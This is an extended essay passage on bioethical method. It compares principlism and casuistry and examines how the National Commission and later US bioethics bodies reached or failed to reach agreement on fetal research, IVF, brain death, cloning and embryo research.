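Beauchamp and Childress use two procedures to get from principles to a verdict. One is *balancing*, which means judging which obligation is weightier in a particular situation. They accept, for instance, that a doctor may sometimes break a patient's confidence to warn someone whom the patient threatens. The weights depend on how serious and likely the harm is and whether a warning would prevent it.

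*Specification* means making a general norm more detailed so that it settles a class of cases. The philosopher Henry Richardson set out the idea in 1990, and Beauchamp and Childress adopted it. Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also does research. As a doctor she must do what is best for her present patients, but as a scientist she tries to gain knowledge for future ones. A hospital could specify her duties by forbidding her to use her own patients as subjects. If that blocked research in everyone's interest, the hospital could allow both roles as long as she told patients about the conflict. The second rule creates a new duty of disclosure.

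The Commission's rule for sick children is an example of specification, although the members finished it long before Richardson wrote about specification. "Do not expose children to risk for other people's benefit" became a rule with an exception for minor increases over minimal risk, under stated conditions. A review board that follows the rule does not have to weigh everything again for each study.

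Arras doubted that specification solves the problem of conflict, because two people can specify the same principle differently. Suppose one hospital lets researchers take blood from a healthy child unless she objects, while another requires her to say yes. Both rules specify respect for persons, and both allow research. Choosing between them requires deciding how much a shy child's silence should count, which is the same kind of judgment that balancing requires.

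That seems right, but specification has a practical advantage. Balancing happens in one case and may leave no rule for later ones. A specified rule is written down, so people can compare it with the next case and revise it if it gives a bad result. Balancing is still necessary because some circumstances are too unusual to yield a sensible general rule.

### Correcting cases and principles against each other

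By 1994 Beauchamp and Childress had adopted reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting judgments and principles until they fit together, to specify and justify norms.

A committee might begin with three judgments about research on healthy children: researchers may weigh them, may not biopsy their livers, and must stop when a child is distressed. The principle that nobody may use a child to benefit others is too strict, because it rules out weighing as well as the biopsy. The principle of doing whatever brings the most benefit allows weighing, but it might also allow the biopsy if the disease were bad enough. All three judgments fit the principle that a child may take a very small risk for others if her parents agree and she does not object.

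The members then try the third principle on a girl of nine whose brother needs her bone marrow. She would need an anesthetic, and the risk is more than very small, yet many people would approve if she is willing. The members can add an exception to the principle because helping a brother differs from helping strangers, or they can decide that they approved too quickly because a girl of nine may not feel free to refuse.

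In medicine, judgments about cases have changed principles, and principles have also overturned settled judgments about cases, as happened with lying to very sick patients. Thomas Percival, an English physician whose 1803 book was the model for the American Medical Association's first code, held that a patient loses the right to the truth when the truth might kill him. Many of his readers would have seen a doctor's kind lie to a very sick man as a paradigm of good practice. American doctors now generally regard it as wrong. Arras attributes this change to a long struggle in which respect for patients' choices won out over doctors' benevolence.

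Reflective equilibrium does not guarantee agreement. Someone with Ramsey's view can give up the judgment that weighing children for research is harmless, and his principles and verdicts will then be consistent. From their fourth edition onward, Beauchamp and Childress have answered that people start with much the same material because the principles come from common morality. They acknowledged that philosophers have since argued mostly about whether this foundation is compatible with a method that lets people revise anything. Even if it is, people can all accept "respect for autonomy" and still disagree about how it applies to a child's silence.

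Arras thought principlists should give up the older hope of objectivity. A doctor who had taken the week-long course in Washington told him that the method was "really objective, based on principles, just like a science". Arras concluded that moral arguments can be more or less reasonable but will never be objective in that way.

### From rivals to near neighbors

Toulmin's 1981 article "The Tyranny of Principles" began the dispute, and the 1988 book made it famous. Gaffney doubted the book's account of the Commission, writing in 1990 that it was "hard to tell from this book what really went on". Gaffney also objected that the book gave no reason to think the members' shared conclusions were correct, a complaint that applies to any argument from consensus, whether people agree on cases or on principles.

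By the mid-1990s the two sides were describing much the same procedure. Jonsen compared moral reasoning to a house in which principles are the frame and circumstances are everything else. Childress admitted that cases and principles influence each other more than he had recognized. Beauchamp called the two approaches compatible, and Arras thought moderate casuists and reformed principlists could both accept reflective equilibrium. Each side tended to think the other had moved. Beauchamp saw a shift in Jonsen's writing, and Keenan saw principlists moving toward the casuists.

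The term "casuistry" remained in use. Tremblay (1999), in *The New Casuistry*, recommended the method to lawyers, who could use it without deciding whether they were Kantians or utilitarians. Doležal (2022), in *Úvod do kazuistické metody (casuistry) a její užití v klinické etice*, a Czech introduction to the method, describes it as one of the most widespread in bioethics and says that writers still often contrast it with principlism, the dominant theory.

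Beauchamp died in February 2025, with the ninth edition of the textbook due that December. In their tribute to him, *In Memoriam*, Childress and Kahn (2025) noted that people still debate whether the Commission's reports on vulnerable groups owed more to principles or to casuistry. Reichlin was still comparing the two approaches in 2026.

One remaining disagreement is about what makes a verdict right. For Jonsen and Toulmin, moral knowledge lay primarily in recognizing clear examples, such as an act of cruelty that a small child knows is wrong. Beauchamp and Childress thought the most secure moral knowledge included general norms. The difference matters when a well-supported principle conflicts with a verdict that everyone has long accepted, as with Percival's kind lie. A principlist can explain why the verdict should be rejected. A casuist can also reject it by citing other cases of deceit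 that people condemn, but must show that the lie at the bedside resembles those cases more than cases of ordinary kindness.

Principlists and casuists also differ on what a commission should leave for the people who apply its work. If "minor increase over minimal risk" seemed too vague, a principlist would write a more detailed rule, while a casuist would publish a set of decided studies, some approved and some refused, with the reasons for each. Cooke pointed out in his dissent that the Commission supplied no such examples. The boards have decided such studies since 1983 but rarely publish their decisions, so one board's judgment about a spinal tap seldom becomes a paradigm case for another.

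## Conditions that helped commissioners with rival theories agree

Members of the National Commission met for two days a month over about four years, with a full-time staff, to work on questions that Congress had chosen. Any of these conditions could have helped people with different moral theories agree, and so could a shared moral outlook. The review boards that apply the rules they wrote, by contrast, mostly work without seeing one another's decisions.

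The members agreed easily on research that might help its subjects, stalled for about a year on research involving children, and never agreed on what to do about drugs that cross the placenta. The same people served throughout, except for two members who died and were not replaced, so their characters and beliefs alone cannot explain why they agreed on some questions and not others.

Most explanations of the commissioners' agreement do not easily account for the fetal report. The members wrote it in about four months, before they had studied informed consent or chosen the Belmont principles, and they were deeply divided over abortion. Even so, nobody voted against the main part of eleven of its sixteen recommendations.

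### Shared perception and shared norms

Toulmin thought the commissioners perceived particular cases in much the same way. He wrote of moral perceptions available to the "natural reason" of all reflective people, whatever their religion. He blamed the deadlock over abortion on people who set an absolute right to life against an absolute right to choose. He thought people who weighed the competing claims could discuss abortion temperately.

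The disagreement about the drug counts against this, since the members accepted the principle and still judged the risk differently.

Toulmin's own history of Roman law also suggests a different explanation. The priests who judged disputes in early Rome cited no rules and did not have to give reasons. He thought this worked because Rome was then a small community whose people shared one tradition and trusted their judges. Once Rome was a large city with an empire, its judges needed rules, and he thought modern societies are more like this later Rome. If he was right, being reflective was not enough for eleven Americans to agree without relying on rules. Either they had more background in common than their religions suggest, or they had become something like a small community themselves.

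One could test for shared perception by asking each member for a private verdict on every case before any discussion. Close agreement at that stage would support Toulmin. If the members agreed only after months of discussion, the discussion would be the better explanation. Toulmin does not report what the members thought at the start.

Beauchamp explained the agreement by saying that people share general norms whatever their theories. He told HHS that the Commission always thought of the Belmont Report's values as applying to anyone who does research on people, in any country. His explanation fits the dispute over the drug better, since people can accept the same norm of equal protection and still differ about what it requires. It is also harder to refute, because it is compatible with almost any pattern of votes.

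If a member had rejected one of the norms outright, that would have been evidence against Beauchamp's view, and none did. But the members were eleven Americans whom a federal department chose for their distinction, so they are a poor sample for learning what all reasonable people believe. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno notes in his encyclopedia entry *Consensus, Role and Authority of* that many cultural groups do not accept the usual bioethical doctrines of truth telling and informed consent.

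People who share norms may also fail to agree on a case. In 1991 the ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the American transplant system, wrote principles for allocating organs. Benjamin, a committee member, reports that it agreed to give medical benefit and fairness equal weight. But its drafting subcommittee could not agree on whether alcoholics who had stopped drinking should compete equally with other patients for scarce livers. A straw vote split 3 to 2, and the final statement gave the arguments on both sides but no conclusion.

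### Examples of clear wrongdoing

Jonsen and Beauchamp remembered the influence of the Tuskegee study differently. Jonsen told OHRP that the study violated all three Belmont principles, because the men gave no consent, got no benefit and belonged to a deprived minority. Beauchamp told HHS that it was "a big red flag" but did little to help the commissioners decide about fetuses, children or prisoners.

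Nobody on the Commission wanted to allow another Tuskegee, and the members learned from that scandal what to forbid. They learned little from it about whether a doctor may do an extra spinal tap on a child with leukemia when the child and her parents agree.

Familiar examples can also mislead. Jonsen said the coercion the members found in prisons was very different from what they had imagined. They found prisoners doing favors for friends and punishing enemies, with research having become part of that system, rather than officials forcing men into studies.

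If shared examples were the main reason the members agreed, they should have agreed least on topics where they had none. The fetal report fits this pattern, because people disagreed about whether the disputed experiments were wrong. Psychosurgery is an exception, because none of the Commission's recommendations on it had more than one dissenter, even though critics and surgeons disagreed about whether the operations were a scandal at all.

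### A narrow question about one practice

Congress asked the commissioners when research on a fetus should be allowed, and they were careful not to answer the larger question of whether a fetus is a person. In the deliberations that Louisell reprinted, they said they had not directly addressed it, and wrote instead that "moral concern should extend to all who share human genetic heritage". People who think a fetus is a person can accept this, and so can people who think it is something less but still deserves respect.

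Commissioners judging research could also do more than approve or reject a study. They could ask researchers to lower the risk, test on animals first or exclude a group of people. A member who disliked a study could often name a change that would make it tolerable. Such a change is much harder to find when members disagree about when life begins.

A review of more than 3,000 scientific papers on fetal research further narrowed the Commission's dispute. Most of the research aimed to help a fetus in danger or to learn about normal development, and some of the rest involved only observation. The members concluded that, as far as they knew, none of these kinds of research had broken accepted ethical standards.

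Gray surveyed the Commission's former members and staff in 1993 and heard back from six of the nine living members and six of the seven staff. Most respondents counted four reports as successes, all close to the Commission's main subject, research on human beings. Three reports outside that subject "sank like a rock", in one former staff member's words. In one of these, the Commission tried to apply the Belmont principles to federal health services.

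The survey measured success, though, and people can agree quickly about a subject none of them cares about. Comparing subjects across bioethics gives better evidence. The philosopher Mark Kuczewski, cited in Moreno's entry, observed that bioethicists had great success helping to build a social consensus on research and on ending life support, but not on universal health insurance. A narrow question still does not guarantee agreement, as the transplant committee found when it considered livers.

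### The members and their working habits

The choice of members probably mattered a great deal. Senators Kennedy and James Buckley, a conservative who opposed abortion, had negotiated the pause in fetal research until the Commission reported. According to Gray, both had "visible hands" in choosing the members. Each side in Congress could therefore expect to trust someone on the panel, which may explain why it included both Louisell and an obstetrician from Harvard.

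Nearly all the members, whatever their theories, had made careers in universities, medicine or law, where people get used to arguing in meetings and losing votes. Gray's respondents attributed the Commission's success partly to its working from "academic rather than political values". Across the ten reports, they named the choice of members as a major help 31 times and as a hindrance 13 times, mostly because of individual members' quirks on particular subjects.

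One could test how much the choice of members mattered by giving the same questions to a panel chosen by one party, or to one that included prisoners and former research subjects. Later commissions whose members changed with the president are a rough version of the first test.

Gray traces the members' good working relations to habits they formed during the fetal report. They met every month on a Friday and Saturday, and from the beginning they had dinner or another social event together on the Friday night. They had elected Ryan as chairman themselves. Within months they asked their executive director, Charles Lowe, to resign. He worked for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research they had to judge. The request made it clear that the members controlled the Commission.

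The commissioners also worked on the text themselves, often going line by line through staff drafts to check that the wording matched exactly what they had agreed. Jonsen told OHRP that he sometimes sat in a hall at NIH with another member and typed out passages for the rest to criticize. Working this way made it easier to agree without sharing reasons, because a member who dislikes a sentence can propose another, and the others can accept it without accepting her argument for it.

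Open-meeting laws, which were still new, let the press and public attend meetings. According to Gray, people were concerned about this at first but came to agree that it helped. However, it also allowed activists to disrupt and end a hearing on psychosurgery.

Of these habits, taking one class of cases at a time has the best evidence, because the members also tried debating a general motion. They made no progress on Cooke's motion about prisoners in March 1976, but they did when they turned to what would make a particular offer unfair. In the fetal report, they first sorted the research into types and agreed on most of them.

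The members kept most of these habits for every report, so the habits explain the general level of agreement better than why it varied by subject. Agreement did not seem to need much time. Five of Gray's respondents thought the deadline had hurt the fetal report, but two thought it was a major help. The members had far longer for the report on children, which ended with two dissents.

### Pressure toward agreement

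Friday dinners can make people listen to one another, but they can also make it harder to disagree. The psychologist Irving Janis called this danger *groupthink*. In his definition, which Benjamin quotes, members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. They may underestimate risks, avoid controversial subjects or ignore unpopular members.

According to a University of Pennsylvania summary, Moreno's *Deciding Together: Bioethics and Moral Consensus* (1995) examines the role of consensus in national commissions and ethics committees, and uses sociology and social psychology to study how groups reach it in practice. In *Consensus, Role and Authority of*, he warns that people in the field should know how "its procedures and products may be distorted".

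Moreno holds that people reach a consensus when they arrive without fixed positions, find the problem puzzling and work out an answer together. In a compromise, they defend their main principles and give way on less important points. An article on decisions in children's intensive care argues that this distinction sometimes breaks down, and notes that Moreno himself thought some disputes too entrenched for anything better than compromise. The article's title and the title of Moreno's book both begin with *Deciding Together*.

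His distinction fits the Commission's two hardest subjects fairly well. Beauchamp recalled that most members were undecided about research on children, so discussion could still change their minds. Several came to fetal research with settled convictions about abortion, and months of discussion did not change those convictions. Unlike most of the explanations, this one suggests in advance that a group will divide on subjects about which its members have already made up their minds.

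Moreno also argues that even superficial agreement on a specific problem is often enough. A group that looks for deeper agreement and fails may damage its solidarity. Ryan seems to have had a similar worry when he refused to reopen the list of three principles.

Pressure to conform affects ethics committees. *Emotions and Ethical Decision-Making in Animal Ethics Committees* reports that the more people in a group share an identity, the more likely they are to suppress opposing views. Disagreeing with an otherwise uniform group may also be distressing. *Exploring the Influence of Bioethical Committees on Ethical Decisionmaking* draws on interviews with 12 members of committees in private companies and organizations, and concludes that groupthink influenced their decisions. But 12 people's accounts of their own committees are weak evidence about a public commission.

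The National Commission had some protection against pressure to agree. Its members came from different professions, and those who lost an argument could publish a dissent. The commission also printed a 5 to 4 vote, which a group afraid of disagreement would probably not have done. The physician Bernard Lo, whose advice Benjamin cites, recommends that a chairman ask for doubts and that committees check secondhand information. The commission's members did visit prisons to check what others had told them.

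Groupthink is a more plausible worry for the Belmont Report than for the rules. Beauchamp told HHS that when he objected to the mixing of respect for persons with beneficence, Ryan did not want to discuss it at all. Ryan's response was roughly the opposite of what Lo advised. Finding out whether other members had silent doubts would require private ballots from the time, or interviews that asked each member about votes they regretted.

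### Staff work between meetings

Beauchamp also said that most of the Commission's hours went into work the members did not see. Between meetings, the staff had about 30 days to turn the members' discussion into text. While he was writing the Belmont Report, he and Michael Yesley, the staff director, discussed the drafts nearly every day and cut passages the members never read. Yesley and Ryan also met privately to plan what came next.

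The staff could have helped the members agree without persuading anyone. Suppose one member says that a child's refusal must be final and another says that parents should decide. A good staff drafter might write that researchers need the parents' permission and must also stop if the child objects. Each member finds her main concern in the text, and neither has to answer the other's argument. By choosing that wording, the drafter also excludes others from the members' consideration.

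Gray's respondents named the staff as a major help 44 times across the ten reports, second only to the studies and papers written for the Commission, at 47. But half the respondents, and Gray himself, had been on the staff. He writes that the staff studied the transcripts closely for guidance and sent out drafts ten days before each meeting, which gave members time to object.

Comparing the transcripts with successive drafts could largely settle whether the staff recorded the members' agreement or helped create it. The staff recorded an agreement if the final wording mostly follows what members had said, and helped create one if members accepted solutions that none of them had proposed. Members could still have sincerely accepted the staff's ideas, but the staff's role would weaken the claim that they all saw the same answer in the case and give some support to the charge that commissions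 manufacture consensus.

### Ways to agree without deciding

The members had several ways to agree on a recommendation without agreeing on the cases it covered. One was to permit a practice under certain conditions, as they did with drug trials in prisons. A member who opposed the trials could expect few prisons to meet the conditions, while a member who favored them could hope that some prisons would improve enough to do so.

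Commissioners could also agree on a vague term. In the fetal report, they allowed nontherapeutic research only if its risk was minimal, but conceded that "minimal" involves a value judgment and that doctors would disagree about it. They left each study's reviewers to decide whether its risk was minimal.

The third way commissioners reached agreement was by referring disputed questions to another body, as they did in the reports on fetuses, prisoners and children. In the fetal report, members who would have refused the drug studies and members who would have allowed some could vote for the same limit on risk because a national panel would interpret it. This left open whether any of the studies should be allowed.

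In effect, the members asked another mixed group to do what they had been unable to do. They wanted this panel to include people familiar with the country's various ethical outlooks, and to meet in public. They also wrote that a study with special problems should go ahead only if it "does not offend community sensibilities".

They also postponed questions. Several members thought a pregnant woman's consent should be enough for nontherapeutic research directed at her, but others disagreed. Someone proposed giving the fetus its own advocate, and the members put off the idea until their later study of consent.

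Commissioners sometimes recommended the least that everyone would accept, as they did on the timing and method of an abortion, a recommendation that passed 6 to 2. The report says no member wanted a weaker rule, so the two who voted no presumably wanted a stricter one.

A review body can have good reasons to leave a question open, such as waiting for missing facts. In Jonsen's polio example, the members could not know the facts in advance. The drug example already specified the timing and the possible injury, but the members still disagreed about values, and a review body cannot count on such a dispute going away.

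The members reached much of their agreement without these methods, including their agreement on the rules for research meant to help the fetus. The agreement that did depend on the methods was mostly on the questions the members found hardest.

### Changing one condition at a time

The table gives guesses at how the Commission's work on its fetal report might have gone if one condition had been different and the others the same. The conditions are listed from best to least supported by the evidence. This method understates the importance of conditions that can replace one another. For example, a firm chairman might have kept the members civil without any dinners.

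| Condition | What changes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to avoid deciding | The members must say which drug studies they would allow | They still agree on treatment, but the 8 to 1 majority on research before abortion probably breaks up |
| A narrow question | Congress asks when a fetus becomes a person | They publish several rival answers |
| Choice of members | Three of the eight in that majority share Louisell's views | The vote is 5 to 4, and the agreement on treatment survives |
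| One class of cases at a time | They debate a general motion on fetal research first | They lose weeks they cannot spare, and may return to types of research |
| Shared norms | Half the members think benefit to society justifies using anyone | They cannot agree on consent or on limits to risk |
| Staff work | Other people draft from the same transcripts | The wording changes, and perhaps some of the bargains |
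| Social ties and pressure to agree | They deliberate by mail and vote in secret | There are probably more dissents, though nobody can say how many |
| Known scandals | Nobody has heard of Tuskegee | They still require consent, which the Nuremberg Code already did |
| Shared perception of cases | They have no common intuitions about particular cases | They have to argue from principles, and probably agree on less |

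The evidence is strongest that ways to avoid deciding helped commissioners agree, because members described these methods in their own reports and used them where they disagreed most. The evidence for a narrow question is almost as strong, since members said openly which question they were not answering. Neither condition could have produced agreement by itself. A vague limit on risk, for example, attracts votes only from people who already want some limit.

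Shared norms might matter more than their place here suggests. Their effect is hard to measure because every member of the Commission accepted them, leaving no case without them for comparison. Shared perception is hard to measure for the same reason, and also because agreement on a verdict looks much the same whether members saw the answer at once or reached it through discussion. Toulmin may have been right about the five-year-olds, but finding out would have required asking the members for their views before they began talking to each other.

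## Later US commissions: where agreement held and where it broke

The National Commission had only one set of members, so its record cannot show how much of their agreement depended on who they were and how much on the questions they considered. Between 1978 and 2009 the federal government set up seven more bodies to advise on bioethics, with different members, questions and instructions. Most of their members agreed on most of what they recommended. They had the most trouble agreeing about embryos created for research, and how badly they split depended a good deal on who sat on the panel.

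### The Ethics Advisory Board on in vitro fertilization

In *in vitro* fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. According to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*, the US government had given no new grants for IVF research since August 1975. Federal rules required a national ethics board to review such studies first, and no such board existed.

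The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare created the Ethics Advisory Board in 1978. The board had thirteen members, eleven men and two women by the count in Murray's *In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*. A lawyer chaired it, and the members included the philosopher Sissela Bok and an executive of a department-store company. The board also served as the national body that the National Commission had wanted to review disputed fetal studies. In 1979 it approved a study that tested a risky method of diagnosing sickle-cell disease on fetuses whose mothers planned abortions.

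Paul Ramsey, the theologian whose work the National Commission's members had read, testified to the Board on IVF. In his testimony, *On In Vitro Fertilization*, he argued that the United States should not allow it, "not now, not ever". The Board disagreed, and in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) it called the research ethically acceptable, meaning that the research was defensible but still open to legitimate objection.

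They thought the embryo deserved "profound respect", a phrase the National Academies later quoted, but not necessarily all the legal and moral rights of a person. They also accepted creating embryos that would not be transferred to a uterus, as long as the embryos were not kept past the 14-day limit. Tauer, Goodwin and Pellegrino list two of the conditions in *Ethical Issues of Human Embryos Research and Physician-Assisted Suicide*. The research had to aim mainly at making embryo transfer safe and effective, and egg and sperm donors had to give informed consent.

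The Board's members therefore agreed on a verdict and on a rough account of what an embryo is owed. But "profound respect" is vague, and it is hard to say what it requires of a scientist who will discard the embryo within two weeks.

The government did not act on the report and let the Board lapse in 1980. The rule requiring the Board's review stayed in force, so officials could not approve any IVF study until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993. Meanwhile, clinics went on treating patients. The National Academies warned that IVF was reaching the limits of its scientific basis because scientists could not get federal money to study embryos.

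### The President's Commission on death, treatment and access to care

In 1978 Congress created the next body, usually called the President's Commission, to study ethical problems in medicine and research. It worked from 1980 to 1983, and its subjects ranged far beyond research. Jonsen was one of its eleven members for part of that time.

The first was the definition of death. A ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the whole brain has stopped working, and state laws differed on whether such a patient was dead. In 1981 the members proposed a model law under which a person is dead when either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. They rejected the "higher brain" view, which would count permanently unconscious patients as dead even if they breathed on their own. Brock writes in *Public Moral Discourse* that nearly all the states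 adopted the proposal.

The usual reason for the whole-brain standard was that the brain makes the body work as a single organism. By the time the President's Council on Bioethics reviewed the subject in 2008, doctors had described patients whose brains had stopped working but whose bodies, on ventilators, went on healing wounds and fighting infections for months or longer. Most of the Council's members concluded that the old reason had failed, but they kept the standard and gave a new reason for it. They argued that these patients no longer do the basic work of a living thing, such as trying to breathe.

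In 1983 the President's Commission concluded that competent patients may refuse treatment that keeps them alive, and that stopping a treatment is morally no different from never starting it. Brock thought it would be odd for a commission to announce, by a vote of 6 to 5, that patients have a moral right to refuse such treatment. He argued that a majority can properly decide whether to build a park, but only good arguments can settle whether a policy is just. The President's Commission avoided this problem because its members agreed on both the verdict and the main reason for it, which was respect for patients' own decisions.

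The commissioners had more difficulty with access to care. They wrote that society has an ethical obligation to ensure that everyone can get adequate care without excessive burdens, but chose not to say that anyone has a right to it. People who disagree about how much government should do can accept this obligation because it does not settle who must pay or what counts as adequate.

### Abortion politics and the embryo panel

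Congress provided for another commission in 1985, in the same law that set equal standards of risk for fetuses. A board of twelve members of Congress, half from each party, would choose a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee of fourteen people, which took them more than two years. The committee first met in September 1988, with Capron as chairman, but the board was divided over abortion and could not agree on its own chairman. The committee's money ran out in 1989 before it had published anything, so nobody knows whether its members would have agreed.

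After Congress ended the requirement for Board review in 1993, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) appointed a nineteen-member Human Embryo Research Panel to advise it on which studies to fund. Patricia King, who had served on the National Commission, was a co-chair. In 1994 the members agreed that the government could fund research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, normally for no more than 14 days. They thought an embryo deserved serious moral consideration, but less than an infant does.

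The panel split over whether scientists could fertilize eggs to make embryos for research. A majority would have allowed it "for the most serious and compelling reasons", the law professor Rebecca Dresser recalled in a statement printed with the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). She added that because the panel worried about the risks of donating eggs, it wanted to take them only from women already having fertility treatment or gynecological surgery, or from women who had died, if they had consented beforehand or their families agreed.

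King dissented in part. She accepted much of the report, but creating human life solely for other people's use disturbed her, and she thought society had not yet worked out the ideas needed to guide the practice. President Clinton also refused to fund the creation of embryos for research, the question that had divided the panel. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for any research that creates or destroys embryos, which also blocks funding for the research on existing embryos that the panel had agreed to support.

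### The 1997 verdict on cloning a child

Clinton created the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) in 1995. On February 24, 1997, the day after news broke that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, he gave it ninety days to report on cloning. Its eighteen members included Childress, Capron and Bernard Lo. The economist Harold Shapiro, president of Princeton, chaired it.

The scientists had replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with one from an adult sheep's cell. Doing the same with human cells would first produce an embryo, then perhaps a child with nearly the same genes as a living person. NBAC's members considered only the second step, making a child, and set aside research on cloned embryos. They reasoned that another panel had just examined embryo research and that cloning raised no new issue there.

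The National Bioethics Advisory Commission described many objections to cloning a child in *Cloning Human Beings* (1997). A cloned child might feel less like an individual, parents might treat children as objects, and some people might use the method for eugenics. The commission weighed these objections against the value of letting people make their own decisions about having children. Shapiro told Clinton in his cover letter that the members could not agree on all these matters. They did agree that trying to clone a person at that stage was wrong because it would put the fetus in unacceptable danger.

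The safety argument appealed to everyone because it did not depend on the disputed values. The members pointed out that the risk might justify a ban even if people have a fundamental right to try to have children. Someone who believes in that right can therefore support the ban, and so can someone who thinks cloning is wrong in itself.

The members of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission agreed on both the verdict and a reason, but only for the time being. They recommended a federal law against cloning a child that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. In the final chapter, they called whether to allow cloning after that "an open question". An expiry date is another way to agree without settling the question, since members who hope for a permanent ban and members who hope to lift it can both vote for a temporary one.

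Critics noticed this immediately. Pat Mooney, who ran a group critical of biotechnology, complained that the commissioners had reduced a broad moral debate to safety, according to the ETC Group. He was right that the verdict rested on safety, though the members had been open about this and had only three months. In January 2002, a National Academy of Sciences panel similarly opposed cloning a child on scientific and medical grounds alone, and called for a review within five years.

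If scientists cloned a thousand apes and found no more birth defects than usual, NBAC's members would lose their shared reason for a ban and would have to take up the questions they had put off. A member who cared most about reproductive freedom might let an infertile couple try cloning, while one who feared that parents would come to treat children as products might still want a ban.

The President's Council argued in 2002 that the danger of cloning children was a lasting objection to it. Even if scientists perfected cloning in animals, they could not be sure it would work in people, so the first cloned children would be experimental subjects, and some might die or be born disabled. The Council concluded that trying to make cloning safer would break the rules of research ethics, so nobody could ethically find out whether it was safe.

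IVF is an awkward precedent for this argument. The first doctors to use it could not be sure that the children would be healthy either, and Ramsey thought this was reason enough not to try. Millions of healthy children have since been born through IVF, and few people now object to it on grounds of safety. The Council had a better case in 2002, because more than 90 percent of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals failed and many of the clones born alive were deformed. But the argument would be much weaker if the results in apes were as good as those in the imaginary experiment.

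So far the facts have not changed enough to test the agreement. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used to clone Dolly, two healthy babies from 79 embryos transferred to surrogate mothers. Trying this with women today would still expose them and the children to risks that NBAC's members would reject.

Almost no one in Congress wanted cloned children, but Congress never passed the ban on cloning them because members disagreed about cloning for research. According to the President's Council on Bioethics, legislators who opposed destroying embryos wanted to ban all human cloning, including for research, while supporters of the research would accept only a ban on cloning children.

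### The President's Council and the 10 to 7 vote

President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001. His order told members to be guided by the need to explain competing moral positions fully, "rather than by an overriding concern to find consensus" (Federal Register, 2001). When the first chairman, Leon Kass, a physician and longtime critic of cloning, presented the cloning report in July 2002, he said it would be a "deep misunderstanding" to report that the Council had failed to reach consensus, because it had never tried to (President's Council on Bioethics, *Fifth Meeting*, 2002).

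The President's Council on Bioethics still agreed on cloning a child. All seventeen members who took a position wanted a permanent ban. An eighteenth missed most of the meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*.

The seventeen had different reasons. Dresser thought cloning a child might be acceptable in a few cases, but too few to justify the risks of developing the method. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, saw cloning as a way of designing children that fails to treat life as a gift. Michael Gazzaniga, a neuroscientist, rejected most of the moral reasoning in the report, but thought cloning a child was dangerous and "simply an odd concept".

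This agreement is closer to what Toulmin described than anything in the National Commission's printed votes. It may also be more durable than NBAC's agreement, which relied on a shared concern about safety that all its members could have lost at once. If cloning became safe, Dresser might reconsider, but Sandel would have no reason to, so the ban would lose only some of its support.

The members disagreed about cloning embryos for research that would destroy them. Seven wanted to permit it with regulation, three wanted a moratorium and seven wanted a ban. Those who wanted a ban joined the three in recommending a four-year moratorium, giving it a majority of 10 to 7.

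People described that vote in opposite ways. Reason's *Split Decision* reported ten votes against research cloning and seven for it. CBS News reported that the advisers had rejected a ban, and Sandel, who was in the minority, also wrote that most of the Council had rejected one. All of these accounts were correct, because ten members opposed going ahead with research cloning immediately and a different, overlapping group of ten opposed a permanent ban.

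Gilbert Meilaender, a Christian ethicist, would have preferred to ban all human cloning. In his statement he denied that the moratorium was "simply a compromise position" and called it a genuine but partial agreement. He and Dresser agreed about the next four years. After that she might have allowed some of the research, while he hoped the extra time would help make the case against it. By the usual definition, though, Meilaender compromised, because he accepted an outcome he thought second best.

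The ten who signed the recommendation also disagreed about what a cloned embryo is. Robert George, a legal philosopher, believed it was a human being with the same claim to protection as anyone else. Paul McHugh, a psychiatrist, thought one could see it as something like a tissue culture grown from the donor's own cells. Charles Krauthammer, a columnist trained as a doctor, did not believe that an embryo is a person from conception, but he objected to manufacturing embryos to destroy them.

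### What the Council's members disagreed about

George, joined by the philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, argued that people who are asleep or in a reversible coma deserve full respect though they cannot think at the moment, so respect must depend on a capacity of some kind. If it is a capacity that a person can use right away, a six-week-old baby does not have it. If it is the basic capacity that every human being has from the start and develops over time, an embryo has it too. George added that developed abilities come in degrees, so if they were the source of our rights, some people would have more rights than others.

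Sandel answered that if George is right, taking stem cells from a week-old embryo would be as bad as taking organs from a baby, and a scientist who did it would deserve a murderer's sentence. But the bill before Congress set a maximum of ten years in prison. He added that at least half of all embryos in natural pregnancies fail to develop, and people do not mourn them as they mourn children. Meilaender replied that feeling less grief for an embryo does not show that we may destroy it.

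This reply seems right but incomplete. George could say that the bill was just too lenient, but Sandel also showed that few opponents of the research acted or legislated as if an embryo were a child. This suggests that many held a weaker view than George's.

Krauthammer and Sandel disagreed about a narrower question, whether research on embryos left over from IVF differs morally from research on cloned embryos. Krauthammer supported research on the leftover embryos because doctors had created each of them to have a chance of becoming a child, which a cloned research embryo never has. Sandel thought this distinction was too weak because fertility clinics discard tens of thousands of embryos and know in advance that they will. He argued that anyone who accepts this already believes a good enough purpose can justify losing embryos.

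The members had compared these cases as closely as casuists recommend and knew the same facts about IVF, but they still drew the line in different places, much as the National Commission's members had over the drug that crosses the placenta.

Congress adopted neither the moratorium nor the regulations. In 2013, scientists in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos without federal money. *Cloning Then and Now*, from The New Atlantis, a journal critical of cloning, reports only 85 results for "human cloning" in a newspaper database in the week after the scientists announced their work.

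Members of the President's Council on Bioethics could still agree on limits. In a 2004 report on reproductive technology, they proposed that Congress ban, among other things, research on embryos past a certain age, which Congress would set at between 10 and 14 days. Members who opposed all embryo research could support this ban without approving of earlier research. The Council presented its proposals as interim measures and did not recommend a new regulatory agency.

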